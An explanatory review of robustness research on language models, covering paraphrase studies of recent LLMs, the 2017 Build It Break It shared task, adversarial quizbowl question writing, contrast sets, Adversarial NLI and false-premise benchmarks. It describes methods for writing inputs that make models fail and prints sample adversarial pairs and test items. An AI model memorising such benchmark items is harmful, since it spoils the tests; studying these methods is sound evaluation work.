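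Pretraining did not always prevent large drops in score. When the similarity task moved from headlines to other news sentences, RoBERTa fell from 91.3 to 75.5 and BERT Large from 88.3 to 63.6. The drop did not shrink with model size, as BERT Large lost 24.7 points and the smaller BERT Base lost 17.1. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that more varied pretraining data helped RoBERTa. The amount of text cannot fully explain the transformers' advantage, because BERT was pretrained on about 3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while one set of word representations in the weaker models came from 840 billion.

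Some of the measured gaps reflected a harder test rather than a failure to generalise. BERT Base lost 6.6 points going from CNN to *Daily Mail* articles but gained 3.6 in the other direction, so the *Daily Mail* questions were probably harder. The study had no human scores to check this against.

### Rewording questions for recent language models

Language models that answer directly from a prompt have replaced BERT, RoBERTa and the SQuAD models. The newer models' training data may include benchmark questions, so many recent studies reword the questions and check whether the models still answer them correctly.

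In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested how rewording questions affected the answers of 13 models, using two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. GPT-4.1-mini wrote several paraphrases of each question, and the researchers discarded those that stayed too close to the original wording or failed either of two automatic checks that the meaning was preserved. They also removed randomness from the models' answers, so that differences would come from the wording.

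Paraphrasing the questions changed average accuracy by only a few points. On GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, every model lost 3.3 to 6.4 points, and GPT-4.1 fell from 94.0% to 89.7%. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, five of the 13 models improved slightly. Faulty paraphrases may account for part of the losses. Human annotators confirmed 92% to 98% of the paraphrases they checked, depending on the dataset, and a few paraphrases that changed a question's meaning could lower a score by several points. Faghih and colleagues report that stricter checks did not change their conclusions. GPT-4.1's most common answer across the wordings of a GSM8K problem was correct 93.6% of the time, so most of its additional errors occurred on only a minority of a problem's wordings.

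Individual answers were less stable than the averages. The team graded answers to factual questions as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and compared the grade for the original wording with the most common grade across wordings. The two grades differed for up to 23% of questions, but some of these differences were between incorrect and not attempted. On SimpleQA, the other factual set, GPT-3.5's grades differed for 21.8% of questions, but it was correct on only 9.1% by the original wording and 6.8% by the most common grade, so at most 15.9 of the 21.8 points can involve a correct answer.

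*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports larger losses. Six models averaged 61.5% on the original questions, 56.4% on paraphrases and 54.5% on versions that referred to things indirectly. On the indirect versions, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B each lost 14.6 points, while GPT-4o went from 58.8% to 59.4%. Qwen3-235B had the best score on the original questions, 83.3%, and the paper treats that model's loss as the clearest sign of reliance on familiar wording, though indirect references can also make a question harder.

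*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that most of the models it tested lost accuracy on paraphrased questions, but their ranking hardly changed, much as with the SQuAD models. If the losses came from memorised questions, they should be more common on older benchmarks, which have had longer to get into training data. The study found a weak tendency in that direction, but it was not statistically significant. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, also found losses on school science questions, but in two small models with 7 billion parameters each, and with paraphrases from models of that size.

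Evidence on syntax is less direct. Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Query?*, analysed GPT-4o's answers to paraphrases of 369,837 questions from 13 datasets. They looked for features that went with more errors, rather than altering a question's grammar and comparing the results. The odds of a worse reliability rating were 1.76 times as high for questions with a complex clause structure and 2.38 times as high for vague ones, but only 1.10 times as high for those with rare words. Superlatives went with slightly fewer errors. The result for vagueness is weak evidence of brittleness, because people may not agree on the answer to a vague question either.

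The controlled studies suggest that rewording typically lowers accuracy by a few points, though some models lose much more and others lose nothing. The studies do not establish how large the effect is for the strongest current systems. The newest models that Faghih and colleagues tested were GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3, and more capable models existed by the time the study appeared in July 2026.

### Which failures exist and how often they occur

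A test on naturally occurring text can estimate how often a system will fail in use. Someone who ran a typical SQuAD model on kitchen reviews could expect its F1 to be about 17 points lower than on the leaderboard, assuming that users ask the kinds of questions the crowdworkers wrote. Adversarial examples cannot provide such an estimate, because the failure rate depends on how hard the writers tried to cause failures. For example, BERT's 0% on swapped subjects and objects does not show how often users would enter such pairs.

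Developers could not tell from the drop on Amazon reviews what to repair, and Miller and colleagues could not find its cause by comparing the questions. McCoy and colleagues started with a guess about word overlap and found a failure that they could describe in a sentence and reproduce thousands of times. Developers can estimate how much such a failure matters by counting how often the construction that triggers it occurs in text from actual use.

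## A shared task between builders and breakers

Build It Break It, The Language Edition, ran in the spring of 2017. "Builders" entered language systems, and "breakers" edited sentences to make those systems fail. Hal Daumé, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, organised it with Allyson Ettinger and Sudha Rao. The participants presented their work in Copenhagen that September. Bender, Daumé and colleagues (2017) edited the proceedings, *Workshop on Building Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems*, which include papers from one building team, two breaking teams and one team that did both.

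### The security contest

The competition was modeled on a contest in writing secure software that faculty and graduate students at Maryland launched in 2014, according to *Daumé Co-Organizes Natural Language Processing Contest* (2017), a notice from the university's computing institute, UMIACS. *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Ruef, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) describes three rounds of that contest from 2015, with 116 teams in all. In the first phase, teams wrote a program to a published specification. One assignment was to program a bank and a cash machine to exchange messages that an attacker on the line could not read or alter.

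In the second phase, breakers read the source code of these programs and submitted test cases that exposed defects. An automatic judge ran each test case on the targeted program and on a reference program, called the oracle, and accepted it only if the oracle passed and the target failed. In one of the contests, the judge rejected 15,314 of 24,796 submissions. In the third phase, builders repaired their programs. If one repair fixed several failing test cases, the organisers counted those cases as one defect, and teams that had found the same defect shared the points for it. Breakers therefore gained little from reporting an obvious bug or reporting the same bug many times.

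The language edition kept the building and breaking phases but dropped the repair phase. Breakers saw a sample of each system's answers instead of its code. There was no oracle, because no reference program exists for English, so the breakers' own labels served as the right answers.

### Phases and timetable

Builders in *Build It, Break It* had a month, from the release of the training data on April 5 to May 5, to submit predictions on the development data, which they received without labels. On May 3, breakers received the sentences they could edit. They received the systems' development predictions on May 8 and had to submit their pairs by May 15. Because these predictions covered different sentences from the ones they were editing, breakers could learn what kinds of mistakes a system made but had to guess whether it would classify a particular original sentence correctly.

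The organisers then shuffled the sentences from all the pairs and sent them to the builders on May 20. Builders had five days to run their systems, unchanged, and return the predictions. Ettinger and colleagues had considered collecting the systems' code, which would have spared builders this second run, but decided to let each team run its own system.

For each pair, breakers had to take one sentence unaltered from the supplied data and write the other by making a small change to it. Ettinger and colleagues wanted the test to stay close to the training data in domain and style, so that systems had a reasonable chance of success. Without the rule, a breaker could have defeated a film-review classifier with legal prose or text messages. The organisers used "minimal pair" more loosely than linguists do. They advised breakers to ask whether they could draw a specific conclusion about a system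 that handled only one sentence of the pair, and encouraged them to record the reason for each change.

### Tasks, data and participants

The competition had two tasks. One was sentiment analysis of film reviews, which Ettinger and colleagues chose partly because it was easy to enter. The other was question-answer driven semantic role labelling (QA-SRL), in which a system answers a question about who did what to whom by selecting words from a sentence. For example, if a sentence says that the team UCD finished as champions "by beating St Vincents in the final", the answer to "Who beat someone?" is "UCD". A breaker might change the ending to "when they beat St Vincents in the final", hoping that the system would answer "they" instead. Breakers could change the sentence but not the question, and the answer had to remain in the sentence.

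| | Sentiment analysis | QA-SRL |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | Wikipedia |
| Training sentences | 6,921 | 5,149 |
| Blind development items | 500 | 814 |
| Items for breakers to edit | 500 | 814 |

Crowdworkers had rated the sentiment sentences on a scale from 0 to 1. The organisers labelled those below 0.4 negative and those above 0.6 positive, and dropped the neutral ones in between. They also supplied ratings for 166,738 phrases from the training sentences. Two of the breaking teams counted 521 sentences to edit, rather than 500.

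Only two teams entered sentiment systems. *Strawman* (Cho, 2017) describes a deliberately naive baseline that averages learned representations of the single words and word pairs in a sentence and passes the average through a small neural network. The system combines the votes of five copies of this classifier, each of which took 10 to 20 minutes to train on a laptop. A team from the University of Melbourne entered two convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which detect informative sequences of three to five words. The team trained one on labelled phrases and the other on labelled sentences.

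The organisers ran three more systems themselves to increase the number being tested. One was a linear classifier that counts sequences of up to three words, and another was the Dynamic Convolutional Neural Network (DCNN) from the University of Oxford. The third, the Recursive Neural Tensor Network (RNTN) from Stanford, combines words into phrases and phrases into sentences by following a grammatical analysis.

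Four teams attacked these systems: Utrecht University, Ohio State University, the Melbourne team and VTeX, a company in Vilnius. A team from the University of Massachusetts Amherst was the only breaker for QA-SRL.

### When a pair breaks a system

A pair "breaks" a system if the system classifies exactly one of the two sentences correctly, no matter which. The organisers wanted to find the boundaries of a system's ability, and a pair locates a boundary only if the system is right on one side of it. If the system gets both sentences wrong, it had already failed on the original, so the breaker learns little about the effect of the change.

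With two labels, this definition means that a system breaks exactly when it gives the same answer to two sentences whose correct labels differ, or different answers to two sentences whose correct labels match. The break rate therefore measures whether the answer changed when it should have, regardless of whether either answer was right, so a system that reversed every correct label would never break.

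Simple baselines show what the numbers mean. A coin-flipper has four equally likely results on a pair, and two of them have exactly one correct answer, so it breaks on half the pairs on average. More generally, a system with accuracy a on every sentence, whose errors on the two members are independent, has an expected break rate of

2a(1 − a)

This is 18% for a system with 90% accuracy, but it is also 18% for a system with 10% accuracy.

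A classifier that always answers "positive" breaks on every pair whose label changes and on no other pair. Its score therefore depends entirely on the breakers' choice of edits. In *Breaking NLP*, Mahler, Cheung and colleagues (2017) report that Ohio State submitted 99 pairs, 12 of which kept the same label. The constant classifier would have broken on the other 87, or 88%. If a team had submitted only pairs with unchanged labels, the same classifier would have had a perfect score.

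The organisers partly made up for this by also scoring builders on F1 over all the sentences, original and edited, which counts every mistake against a system. In practice, the two measures gave conflicting results. The RNTN and the DCNN sometimes answered "neutral", which was not a valid label and so could only hurt their F1. According to Mahler and colleagues, these answers account for most of the Ohio State pairs on which a system got both sentences wrong, and they made the two systems' break rates lower than they might otherwise have been.

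### Scoring the breakers

Ettinger and colleagues define the score of breaker j as

score(j) = (1/N) Σ a_i · b_ij

where N is the number of systems, a_i is the accuracy of system i on the development data, and b_ij is the share of breaker j's pairs that break system i. Suppose that two systems have accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7, and that a breaker's pairs break 30% and 40% of the time respectively. The products are 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.24 and 0.7 × 0.40 = 0.28, and their average is 0.26. The organisers reported scores multiplied by 100, so this breaker would have scored 26.

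The weights give breakers more credit for defeating a good system. A 40% break rate contributes 36 points to the average if the system's accuracy is 90%, and 24 points if it is 60%. But unlike the security contest's scoring, the formula does not divide points for duplicate defects, so a breaker who found one reliable trick could repeat it in every pair and receive full credit each time.

Because the score uses a share rather than a count, finding more failures also does not by itself raise it. Utrecht came first even though its pairs broke each system about 37 times on average, compared with about 72 for Ohio State's. A team that wanted to win should have submitted only the pairs it was most confident would break systems, but developers who want to repair a system would prefer the longer list of failures.

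### Results for the builders

The F1 scores ranged from 0.457 to 0.528, and the published break rates from 24.39% to 28.57%. These break rates seem to be half what they should be. Mahler and colleagues report that their 99 pairs broke the systems 72.6% of the time on average, while the corresponding rates published for the shared task average 36.3%. One of those rates, 34.84%, would mean 34.5 broken pairs out of 99, which is impossible, but it equals 69 divided by 198, the number of sentences in those pairs. Someone evidently divided the number of broken pairs by the number of sentences. All the other published rates fit this explanation, and together they imply a total of 287 pairs. The last column of the table gives the corrected rates.

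| System | Entered or run by | F1 | Published break rate | Broken pairs, out of 287 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strawman | Cho | 0.528 | 25.43% | 146 (51%) |
| CNN trained on phrases | Melbourne | 0.518 | 24.39% | 140 (49%) |
| Linear word-sequence classifier | Organisers | 0.510 | 24.74% | 142 (49%) |
| CNN trained on sentences | Melbourne | 0.490 | 28.57% | 164 (57%) |
| DCNN | Organisers | 0.483 | 25.09% | 144 (50%) |
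| RNTN | Organisers | 0.457 | 25.96% | 149 (52%) |

The correction changes how bad the results look. A system that guessed at random would break on an average of 143.5 of the 287 pairs, which would put it in third place. The actual systems weren't guessing, since their average F1 on the unedited sentences was between 0.75 and 0.84, depending on which breaker had chosen the sentences. On the Ohio State pairs, they mainly failed by keeping the same answer after a change that reversed the opinion. None of the 12 pairs with unchanged labels broke more than half of the systems.

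Strawman came first on F1 and fourth on break rate, but Cho points out that only six pairs separated it from the best system on break rate. Such a small gap is poor evidence of a difference in robustness. A classifier that uses only words and word pairs did about as well as networks that model longer sequences or grammar. Li, Cohn and Baldwin (2017), in *BIBI System Description*, had expected the RNTN and the DCNN to do better on edits involving complex grammar, but found that they didn't. The stray "neutral" answers may explain part of these two systems' low F1, so the comparison is not entirely fair.

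The CNN trained on sentences had the worst break rate, partly because its own builders, the Melbourne team, had used it as the practice target for their breaking program. Of the team's 42 pairs, 33 broke this network, while 17 to 23 broke each of the other systems. Without the Melbourne pairs, the gap between it and the next worst system shrinks from 15 pairs to four.

Ettinger and colleagues looked for pairs that broke only some systems, since these would show how the designs differed, but found that most successful pairs tended to break the systems together. Of Ohio State's 99 pairs, 72 broke more than half of the six systems. This may be because the systems had learned from the same reviews and relied on much the same words, or because some of the breakers' labels were wrong, which would make every sensible system appear to fail.

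### Hand-written and generated pairs

The Utrecht and Ohio State teams wrote their pairs by hand, drawing on their knowledge of grammar, meaning, conversation and the world. The other two teams generated theirs with programs.

Melbourne's program used reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from rewards. It deleted words from a sentence and earned a reward when the deletions made the practice CNN worse at predicting the correct label. Once it had learned which words mattered, the program tried to replace them with synonyms from a dictionary database, or with antonyms that the network failed to recognise. People then removed garbled or ambiguous sentences and corrected small grammatical errors. Only 42 of the 521 supplied sentences produced a pair that the team considered good enough to submit.

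VTeX trained a neural network to reproduce film-review sentences, then retrained separate copies on all the task sentences, only the positive ones, and only the negative ones. The team hoped the positive copy would make sentences more favourable and the negative copy would make them less so. Half of the output contained gaps where the network produced no word, and many of the other sentences were unchanged. From about 150 altered sentences, the team picked 100 with meaningful changes. The method did not search for weaknesses in any system.

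The break rates in the table below are shares of pairs, corrected as before. The numbers of pairs for Utrecht and VTeX are inferred from the published percentages.

| Team | Method | Pairs | Average break rate | Range over the six systems | Average F1 on originals | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utrecht | By hand | 49 | 74% | 67–80% | 0.84 | 31.17 |
| Ohio State | By hand | 99 | 73% | 69–79% | 0.79 | 28.66 |
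| Melbourne | Program, with human correction | 42 | 51% | 40–79% | 0.75 | 19.28 |
| VTeX | Program, with human selection | 97 | 18% | 13–23% | 0.83 | 7.48 |

The published scores use the halved break rates, so correcting the rates would double every team's score without changing the order. The scores also depart from the published formula. Li and colleagues state that the weight was each system's F1 on the original sentences in a breaker's own pairs, rather than its accuracy on the development data, and the numbers confirm this. For Ohio State, 0.79 × 36.3 gives 28.7. A breaker could therefore gain by editing sentences that systems found easy. Utrecht's break rate was less than two points higher than Ohio State's, and about two thirds of its lead in the final score came from the weights.

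The hand-written pairs were clearly more effective, and they worked about equally well against all six systems. Melbourne's pairs matched the hand-written ones against the network on which the program had practised, but their average break rate on the other five systems was 46%. The program had apparently found some weaknesses specific to its target, while the linguists had guessed at weaknesses common to systems of that period. Li and colleagues do not call their automatic method a success, mainly because it produced so few usable sentences. VTeX's pairs broke systems less often than they would have if errors on the two sentences in a pair were independent. In that case, a system that is right on 83% of sentences would break on 28% of pairs, even if the edits made the sentences no harder.

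With only two teams on each side, the comparison can't separate the effect of the method from the skill of the people using it. The kinds of edits may also have differed. Most of Ohio State's edits reversed the label, and those were the ones that worked. If the programs produced more synonyms and fewer reversals, that would partly explain their lower break rates. Writing by hand was also slow. Mahler and colleagues had a large team but still struggled to reach the 100 pairs the organisers had requested, and two of the other three teams produced only about half as many.

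### The organisers' lessons

Ettinger and colleagues found some of the breakers' labels questionable. They had collected additional labels from crowdworkers so that teams could look for large disagreements, but they scored the systems against the breakers' own labels. Staliūnaitė and Bonfil (2017), the winning team from Utrecht, chose labels by asking themselves whether they would watch the film after reading the comment, and whether the comment would be likely to accompany a five-star rating. In *Breaking Sentiment Analysis of Movie Reviews*, they warn that other people might not share all of their judgements and that some items have several plausible readings.

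One of Ohio State's edits shows the difficulty. The original review calls a film a bizarre and sometimes repulsive exercise that is "a little too willing" to swoon in its own weird embrace. The edited version says "just willing enough", and the team labelled it positive. All six systems classified it as negative, and Ettinger and colleagues concluded that they could not recognise the positive effect of "just enough". But "repulsive" is still in the sentence, and some readers would probably call it negative too.

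Doubtful labels are especially harmful under the breaking rule because, in a task with two labels, a single wrong label always reverses the result for the pair. A system that judged both sentences correctly counts as broken, and a system that judged only one correctly counts as unbroken. Ettinger and colleagues recommended that future competitions add a phase in which outside judges check the labels. Checking only the labels that a builder or another breaker had contested could save money.

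The organisers also found that some breakers had changed sentences too much. For example, Ohio State turned "a grim excuse for a romantic comedy" into "a grimly compelling horror film". Mahler and colleagues meant to test whether systems account for grimness suiting horror films but not romantic comedies, but the edit also replaced the insult "excuse" with the compliment "compelling", so it is impossible to tell from a system's answer which change it responded to. Ettinger and colleagues called for a clearer definition of a minimal pair and for outside review of the pairs.

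Even a tight pair is only one example, so Ettinger and colleagues wanted several pairs for each phenomenon before drawing firm conclusions. Mahler and colleagues agreed, adding that 521 sentences gave them too few chances to repeat the same construction. The organisers considered letting breakers write both sentences themselves, provided they stayed within the domain. That would make repetition easier, but it would no longer guarantee that one sentence in each pair came from a real review. Mahler and colleagues were already worried about unnatural sentences, which probably break systems more easily, and they had no way to check how natural their own were.

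No outside builders entered a system for QA-SRL, so the organisers supplied the only one, a simple classifier that chose among words near the verb in a grammatical analysis. Their report concentrates on sentiment analysis, although they had considered QA-SRL promising because it demands more linguistic ability. They suggested that in future a breaking phase be added to an existing shared task that already had participants.

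Recruiting builders was a problem for sentiment analysis as well. They had the heavier burden because they had to submit two sets of predictions on a short timetable. Ettinger and colleagues also suspected that people were reluctant to submit their work to be broken, and proposed anonymous entries. In the invitation on *Build It, Break It*, potential breakers were asked whether they were sick of language-processing researchers claiming to have solved problems with naive models, which may also have discouraged builders. Cho risked little by entering a system he had named Strawman, and Melbourne was the only outside team to submit systems it had chosen for their strong performance.

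## How writers find inputs that systems get wrong

The linguists who wrote pairs by hand in 2017 could not look inside the systems they were attacking, so they guessed at weaknesses. For example, Mahler and colleagues expected that systems would not have learned that bricks are heavy. They took a review that called a film "as pretty and light as a feather on the wind" and replaced "feather" with "brick". The edited sentence still contains "pretty" and "light", so a system that relies on such words should still answer "positive", while a reader will recognise the sarcasm. Five of the six systems got the edited sentence wrong.

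In most adversarial writing, the writer forms a hypothesis about what a system can't do, makes a small edit to test it, predicts that the system will answer wrongly, and checks that other people would still answer correctly. A small edit makes it easier to trace a wrong answer to the changed words.

### Four kinds of edit

The Ohio State team sorted its edits by the knowledge a reader needs to understand them. The table gives examples the team chose because they were especially effective.

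| Knowledge needed | Original | Edited version | Systems wrong on the edited version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word form and syntax | made me laugh harder than any movie | made me laugh less than any movie | 6 of 6 |
| | A remarkably convincing examination of heroism | A remarkably unconvincing examination of heroism | 4 of 6 |
| Meaning | they took every cliche in there | they avoided every cliche in there | 6 of 6 |
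| | just too dumb to make the grade | just dumb enough to make the grade | 5 of 6 |
| Speaker's intent | The performances are uniformly superb | The marketing was uniformly superb | 6 of 6 |
| | I think it's a sweet film | I think it's a film | 5 of 6 |
| World knowledge | An inspiring story for teens and up | An inspiring story for racists | 6 of 6 |

The edits in the "speaker's intent" group rely on pragmatics, the inferences people draw from a speaker's choice of words. Nothing in "The marketing was uniformly superb" is negative, but a reviewer who praises only the marketing presumably had nothing good to say about the film.

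The Utrecht team used many of the same devices. Staliūnaitė and Bonfil report that most errors came from words such as "hardly", "barely" and "supposedly", which express a judgement without being positive or negative on their own. Only about half the systems recognised that calling *Munich* "hardly more measured and classy" than Spielberg's action films is a criticism. Almost all correctly classified a sentence saying that *Pride and Prejudice* "is" a gorgeous adaptation, but missed the criticism when the team changed "is" to "could have been". Changes that relied on world knowledge caused fewer errors. Only a few systems missed the insult when the team changed "Shakespearean in its violence" to "EL James-ian in its violence" and made a similar substitution later in the sentence.

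Mahler and colleagues also found that pragmatic edits had the highest break rate and edits requiring world knowledge had the lowest. The 27 pairs that broke at most half of the systems included all twelve with unchanged labels, eight that changed the meaning of individual words and seven that relied on world knowledge. If these groups don't overlap, they account for all 27 pairs, so every label-reversing edit of any other type broke a majority of the systems. The team did not test the differences between types for statistical significance, partly because it could not tell whether its examples represented naturally occurring hard cases.

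The pairs with unchanged labels show how a system can pass a test for the wrong reason. Mahler and colleagues changed "This is one of the worst movies of the year" to "This is not one of the worst movies of the year" and labelled both negative. No system failed on this pair, but a classifier that relied only on the word "worst" would also have passed. They concluded that they should have left out such pairs.

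A system can also fail for a reason unrelated to the writer's hypothesis. The Ohio State team twice added sarcastic quotation marks, as in 'Russell is "terrific"', and broke all six systems both times. The Utrecht team defeated every system with a review that called a film nonsense but ended with the grade "A+". Staliūnaitė and Bonfil suspect that the systems removed such characters before classifying the text. If they also removed quotation marks, the classifier received identical text for the original and edited sentences about Russell and could not have given different answers. That would still be a failure, but it would not show whether the classifier could learn to recognise sarcasm.

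### What one pair can prove

When the Ohio State team changed "a little too willing" to "just willing enough", all six systems went on answering "negative".

If the team's label is right, the pair proves that none of the systems detected the change of opinion. Ettinger and colleagues concluded that the systems could not recognise the effect of "just enough", but the pair does not prove this stronger claim. Both sentences contain "bizarre", "repulsive" and "weird", so a system might have learned that "just enough" is favourable and still have answered "negative" because those other words outweighed it.

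Two more sentences would help separate these explanations. "The plot is just strange enough to hold your attention" uses the phrase without the insults. "A bizarre (and sometimes repulsive) exercise that's a joy to watch" keeps the insults but replaces the phrase with plain praise. A system that fails only on the first probably has trouble with "just enough", while one that fails only on the second is probably giving too much weight to the insults.

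One system correctly classified the edited sentence in the pair about a film "just dumb enough to make the grade", which is some evidence against the stronger conclusion. But that sentence also contains an insult, so we can't tell from it why the other five systems failed.

### Writing with the model's guesses in view

The 2017 breakers saw only a sample of each system's answers. *Trick Me If You Can* (Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2018) gave writers an interface that showed a model's top five guesses as they typed and highlighted the words that had influenced its top guess.

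The writers came from the community around Quizbowl, a quiz competition for schools and universities. Its questions are paragraphs that begin with obscure clues and end with easy ones, and a player can interrupt as soon as they know the answer. The writers tried to make the model answer wrongly, or at least delay its first correct guess, while keeping the question fair for people. They had no time limit and could submit a question even if it hadn't fooled the model. The researchers offered prizes for questions used in live matches.

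In the first round, the target was an information retrieval system, which searches for texts that share words with the question. In the second round, writers could attack either this system or a recurrent neural network (RNN), which processes the words in order. To find the influential words for the RNN, the interface estimated how much the score for its answer would fall without each word:

importance of word i = v_i · ∂f/∂v_i

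Here v_i is the list of numbers that represents word i, and f is the model's score for its chosen answer. The product approximates how much f changes when every number in v_i is set to zero. For the retrieval system, the interface highlighted the matching words.

Wallace and colleagues illustrate the process with a question about Johannes Brahms. The writer begins with Karl Ferdinand Pohl, who showed Brahms the music behind his *Variations on a Theme by Haydn*, and the model answers correctly almost at once. The writer notices that Pohl's name appears on Brahms's Wikipedia page and instead describes him as the archivist of the Vienna Musikverein. The model now answers Chopin. When the writer adds the title of the piece, the model answers correctly again, so the writer gives the title in German.

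In all, 115 writers produced 1,213 questions. The first-round questions were harder than regular ones for all three models tested, including a deep averaging network that the writers had never seen. When given complete questions, that network's accuracy fell from 54.1% on regular questions to 32.4% on the first-round ones, a relative loss of 40%.

To check whether the adversarial questions were also harder for people, the researchers read 60 of them and 60 regular championship questions to intermediate and expert players. The players answered 89.7% of the adversarial questions correctly and 84.2% of the regular ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also interrupted the adversarial questions earlier, with 41.6% of the question still unread, compared with 28.3% for the regular ones. The adversarial questions were therefore no harder for experienced quiz players, though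 many other people might have been unable to answer either kind.

The same pattern appeared in live competition. A system from the company Studio Ousia had beaten a team of expert players 475–200 on regular questions, but it lost 300–30 to a comparable team on questions written against the retrieval system.

Questions written against the retrieval system also fooled the neural models, but questions written against the RNN barely affected the retrieval system. One reason may be that writers could mislead the RNN by adding unfamiliar clues, which the retrieval system largely ignored. For example, in a question about Tiananmen Square, a clue about "the history of shaving" stopped the RNN from recognising another clue that it had previously answered correctly.

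The researchers read the edit histories of 100 questions to find out what made them difficult. Some questions belonged to more than one category:

- Paraphrases of familiar clues occurred in 38%.
- New clues, absent from the models' data, occurred in 26%.
- Several steps of reasoning were necessary in 25%. One question asked for the man whose memorial was the site of the "I Have a Dream" speech, and the models failed to answer Abraham Lincoln.
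- Combinations of facts that the models had seen separately occurred in 15%.
- Clues that suggested the wrong type of answer, such as an actor instead of a president, occurred in 7%.
- Logic or arithmetic was necessary in 5%.

The paraphrases are the clearest evidence of brittleness, because the models had seen the same facts in other words. A model that fails on a new clue may simply never have seen the fact.

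### Editing test items without a model

The questions that fooled only the neural models show that someone writing against a live model may end up documenting the quirks of one system. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, therefore had experts edit test items without seeing any model's answers. The paper recommends that a dataset's creators list the abilities it should test, draw items from its test set, and make small edits that usually change the correct answer. An original item and its edited versions form a contrast set.

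Experts edited examples from ten datasets, usually spending one to three minutes on each edit. Edits to a set of sentences with ambiguous grammar took about 15 minutes each. One such edit changed "They demanded talks with local US commanders", where the "with" phrase modifies "talks", to "They demanded talks with great urgency", where it modifies "demanded".

Besides scoring the edited items, Gardner and colleagues calculated consistency, the share of contrast sets in which a model gets every item right, including the original:

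consistency = (number of sets with no errors) / (number of sets)

Consistency is a stricter measure than the break rate of the 2017 task. A classifier that reversed every correct label would have zero consistency. So would one that always answered "positive", if every set contained both labels. But consistency depends on the size of the sets. If a model is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, its expected consistency is 81% (0.9²) for sets of two items and 59% (0.9⁵) for sets of five.

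The table gives results for six of the datasets. The scoring measures differ between datasets, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Task (dataset) | Model on originals | Model on edited items | Consistency | People on originals / edited items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDb) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 94.3 / 93.9 |
| Whether an argument supports a claim (PERSPECTRUM) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 91.5 / 90.3 |
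| Whom or what an expression refers to (Quoref) | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 95.2 / 88.4 |
| Applying causes to new situations (ROPES) | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 76.0 / 73.0 |
| Counting and comparing facts in a passage (DROP) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 | Not tested |
| Attaching phrases to the right word (UD English) | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 | Not tested |

The people tested were members of the research team who had not written the items they answered. They scored almost the same on film reviews before and after the edits, so bad or difficult items are unlikely to explain the model's loss of 9.6 points. On Quoref they lost 6.8 points, nearly half as much as the model, so greater difficulty may explain part of the model's drop.

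The grammar result shows what a consistency score can add to separate accuracy scores. The parser was right on both the original and edited sentences 17.3% of the time. If its errors on the two had been independent, the figure would have been about 30% (0.647 × 0.460). The parser often kept the same attachment whatever followed the preposition, as though "demanded talks with" were enough to determine it. Yet it had scored 95.7% on a standard parsing benchmark, where any particular sequence of three words is rare.

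DROP has a similar weakness. Its questions about the order of events typically follow the order of the passage, so a model can do well without working out the dates. In a sample of 100 edited questions, the model's F1 was 47.3 on those where the experts had rearranged the events and 67.5 on those where they had added reasoning steps.

A contrast set can reveal a model's weaknesses, but it cannot prove that the model has the ability being tested, because experts can write only a few of the possible edits. Gardner and colleagues note that ordinary and adversarial test sets have the same limitation.

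### What crowdworkers used against inference models

Adversarial NLI is a large dataset of sentence pairs that crowdworkers wrote over three rounds to fool live models. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020) examines the types of inference these pairs require. A linguist spent several hundred hours labelling the 3,200 pairs in the development sets, using 40 types of inference grouped under broader headings. The linguist applied a label only if that type of inference helped determine the right answer.

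The table gives the percentage of pairs in each broad category. A pair could belong to several.

| Inference needed | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside facts, or judging what is plausible | 58.4 | 62.7 | 63.9 |
| Negation, comparison, idioms and other basic inferences | 31.4 | 41.2 | 50.2 |
| Numbers, including dates and ages | 40.8 | 38.5 | 20.3 |
| Syntax, implied meaning or wordplay | 29.5 | 29.1 | 25.6 |
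| Names, family relations and references | 24.5 | 29.4 | 27.5 |

In one pair, the text describes *Toolbox Murders* as a 2004 remake of a 1978 film of the same name. The crowdworker wrote that *Toolbox Murders* "is both 41 years old and 15 years old". The model chose "contradiction", but the statement was true of the two films together in 2019. Answering correctly requires arithmetic, knowing the current year and recognizing that one title can refer to two films. The label was out of date a year later because the films' ages had changed.

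Pairs that depended on numbers became half as common by the third round. Williams and colleagues suggest that models learned to handle them by training on earlier rounds, so fewer of these attacks succeeded. But the second-round model had already trained on first-round data, and the share fell by only 2.3 points in that round. The large drop came in the third round, when the organisers added texts from sources other than Wikipedia. The drop could also have happened because the new texts contained fewer dates and ages.

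The percentages cover only successful attacks, so they don't show which inferences were hardest for the models. A category can be large because many writers tried it rather than because it often worked.

### False premises

Writers can also hide a mistake in the question and see whether the model corrects it. Szelestey, Snelders and colleagues (2026) built 400 such questions about health, finance and law for *AdversaRiskQA*. They took a true statement, reversed or distorted it, introduced it with "As we know", and added a question on a related subject. They hypothesized that models tend to accept a claim if the user sounds confident. GPT-5 drafted material for the questions and people checked it against reliable sources, so the questions are not purely human-written.

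Another model, GPT-5-mini, graded each response on whether a reader would realise from it that the premise was false. Its grades matched those of human reviewers on 90% to 95% of a sample. GPT-5 succeeded on an average of 90.2% of the questions, while the five open models averaged between 69.3% and 78.2%. GPT-5 may have had an advantage because it helped draft the questions and had probably contributed facts it had already learned.

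Many of the open models' failures were unrelated to the false premises. Some responses were invalid because they were empty, repeated the question or contained stray formatting instructions. When the researchers removed every question that had produced an invalid response from any model, Qwen3-Next-80B's score rose from 73.3% to 94.7% and overtook GPT-5's, which was 91.4%.

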